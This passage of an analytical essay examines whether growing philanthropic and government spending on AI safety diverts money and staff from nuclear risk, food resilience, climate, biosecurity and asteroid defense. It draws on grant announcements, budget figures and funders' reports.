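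*ALLFED emergency appeal* argues that work on food resilience has become so poorly funded that another dollar there is competitive with one spent on AI safety. It does not dispute that AI should receive more money in total. *Support ALLFED at a critical juncture for global food resilience* (2025) put the cost of keeping the core team and its main projects going for a year at about $400,000.

### Whether the lost grants matter

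Private grants are a tiny part of nuclear spending. Longview's $45 million is about 2 percent of the $2.3 billion a year that it says the US government spends on arms control, safeguards and threat reduction. Including other countries' spending would lower the share to perhaps 1 percent. Toma instead compares private grants with the $63.4 billion a year that the United States spends on its nuclear forces, and they equal less than 0.1 percent of that amount.

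People have drawn opposite conclusions from these small shares. If private and public money buy the same things, MacArthur's exit made little difference. With logarithmic returns, removing $15 million from a total of about $2.35 billion raises the value of the next dollar by less than 1 percent. If private donors instead pay for work that governments will not do, the relevant total is the $47 million in private grants, and losing $15 million of it raises the value of the next private dollar by nearly half.

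Some of the work donors fund clearly differs from what governments do. Donors pay for unofficial talks between former officials and scientists from rival countries, which can continue when governments are not speaking to each other. Founders Pledge estimates that such programmes involving the United States receive only $1 million to $4 million a year from donors. Toma adds that governments pursue narrow national interests, so somebody independent has to check them.

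Longview's best example is the Cooperative Threat Reduction program, which privately funded researchers helped develop before the US government paid for it. Longview also credits the Pugwash Conferences, privately funded meetings of scientists from both sides of the Cold War, with helping shape two arms control treaties.

Mitchel Wallerstein, a MacArthur vice-president, was less sure that private support had helped end the Cold War. Persbo and Seyle quote him as saying in 2001 that many analysts thought it "probably did not have a major impact". Longview and Toma both want more donors to enter the field, so they have reason to pick successes. Their examples suggest that private grants are not interchangeable with government money, but a few successes over sixty years are not enough to estimate what an average $15 million buys.

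### Money that came in

Longview, one of the largest donors to AI safety, began funding nuclear work because MacArthur was leaving the field. It now has four full-time nuclear grantmakers and has made more than 50 grants. Founders Pledge, which advises donors on AI risk, also funds nuclear work. Both belong to the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, which the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation, launched in April 2025. Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* reports that the consortium committed the money for two years.

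The consortium received nearly 500 applications in its first round and funded 12 projects for $5.44 million, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026). Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* puts the total cost of the promising proposals at over $68 million, so the consortium funded about 8 percent of them by value. The promising proposals it turned down would have cost more than the whole field receives in a year. Nuclear groups could therefore probably use more money, though "promising" is the funders' own word, and some of the rejected projects may not have been worth funding.

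Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded by Carnegie Corporation* (2026) appeared on the same day. Eight of its 20 grants are also part of the consortium's round, so the two announcements total about $10.7 million, not the $13.6 million reached by counting the shared grants twice. This total is less than MacArthur alone used to give in an average year.

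Longview and Founders Pledge have made nuclear grants, so donors worried about AI also fund work on other risks. This is not evidence that concern about AI led to the grants, since Longview's stated reason was MacArthur's exit from nuclear funding.

The case that AI risk brings in money for other risks is stronger in biosecurity, because AI might help someone design a pathogen. Coefficient is expanding its AI and biosecurity grants together, and OpenAI and Anthropic have promised credits to Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab. The two companies would have had little reason to support the lab if their models had no bearing on biological risk.

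Giving to AI safety can have only a limited effect on total funding for climate work and asteroid defense. Donors give $15 billion a year to cutting emissions, and that sum would have shrunk by less than 4 percent even if every dollar given to AI safety in 2025 had come from climate work. Small fields within climate work, such as preparing for tipping points, could still lose a large part of their funding if one donor left. Asteroid defense has little private money to lose because governments fund almost all of it.

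### Government budgets

Public budgets give the crowding-out claim even less support. Chevalier noted in 2025 that planetary defense was kept while AI risk spending was cut, the reverse of what the claim predicts. Congress funds NASA and the American AI testing centre through the same annual spending bill, so the two compete for money. But the centre's requested budget for 2027 is $28 million, less than a tenth of what NASA spends on planetary defense.

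The House committee that wants to cut the American nonproliferation account cited foreign dependence on the United States, not AI safety, as its reason. The clearest transfer in the nuclear accounts is of equipment for disposing of plutonium, and it benefits warhead production.

### Staff and attention

A rich donor can fund both AI and nuclear work, but a researcher who moves to AI usually gives up other work. *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* draws on more than 25 conversations in early 2024, mostly with senior managers and researchers. It attributes the growth in AI safety staff partly to newcomers and partly to organisations shifting effort from other subjects, citing Rethink Priorities' new AI policy think tank as an example.

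The author had the impression that AI or related problems took up at least 60 percent of the resources that effective altruists devoted to catastrophic risk. Even people working on biological risk had turned largely to its overlap with AI. One reader complained that all but three of the post's points were about AI and asked for news of other risks. The author's impression is better evidence of diversion than the nuclear grants, but it comes from one person's conversations within one movement.

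Toma feared that MacArthur's exit would cause a large and perhaps irreversible loss of nuclear experts. MacArthur's evaluation found a milder result by 2024. Nearly half of the ten core organisations MacArthur had supported had found some replacement money, though most still worried about keeping up their work. Some grantees reported that women and people of colour who had recently joined the field were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions. The evaluation does not mention AI as a reason.

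Nuclear donors have begun to cite AI as a reason to fund their cause. Axios reports that the consortium's priorities include the effects of AI and space technology on nuclear weapons, and Longview emphasizes AI in military systems. So far this has changed the donors' arguments more than their grants. Only one of Carnegie's 20 grants, for $400,000, is explicitly for work on the link between AI and nuclear policy, and one other supports using AI to simulate crises.
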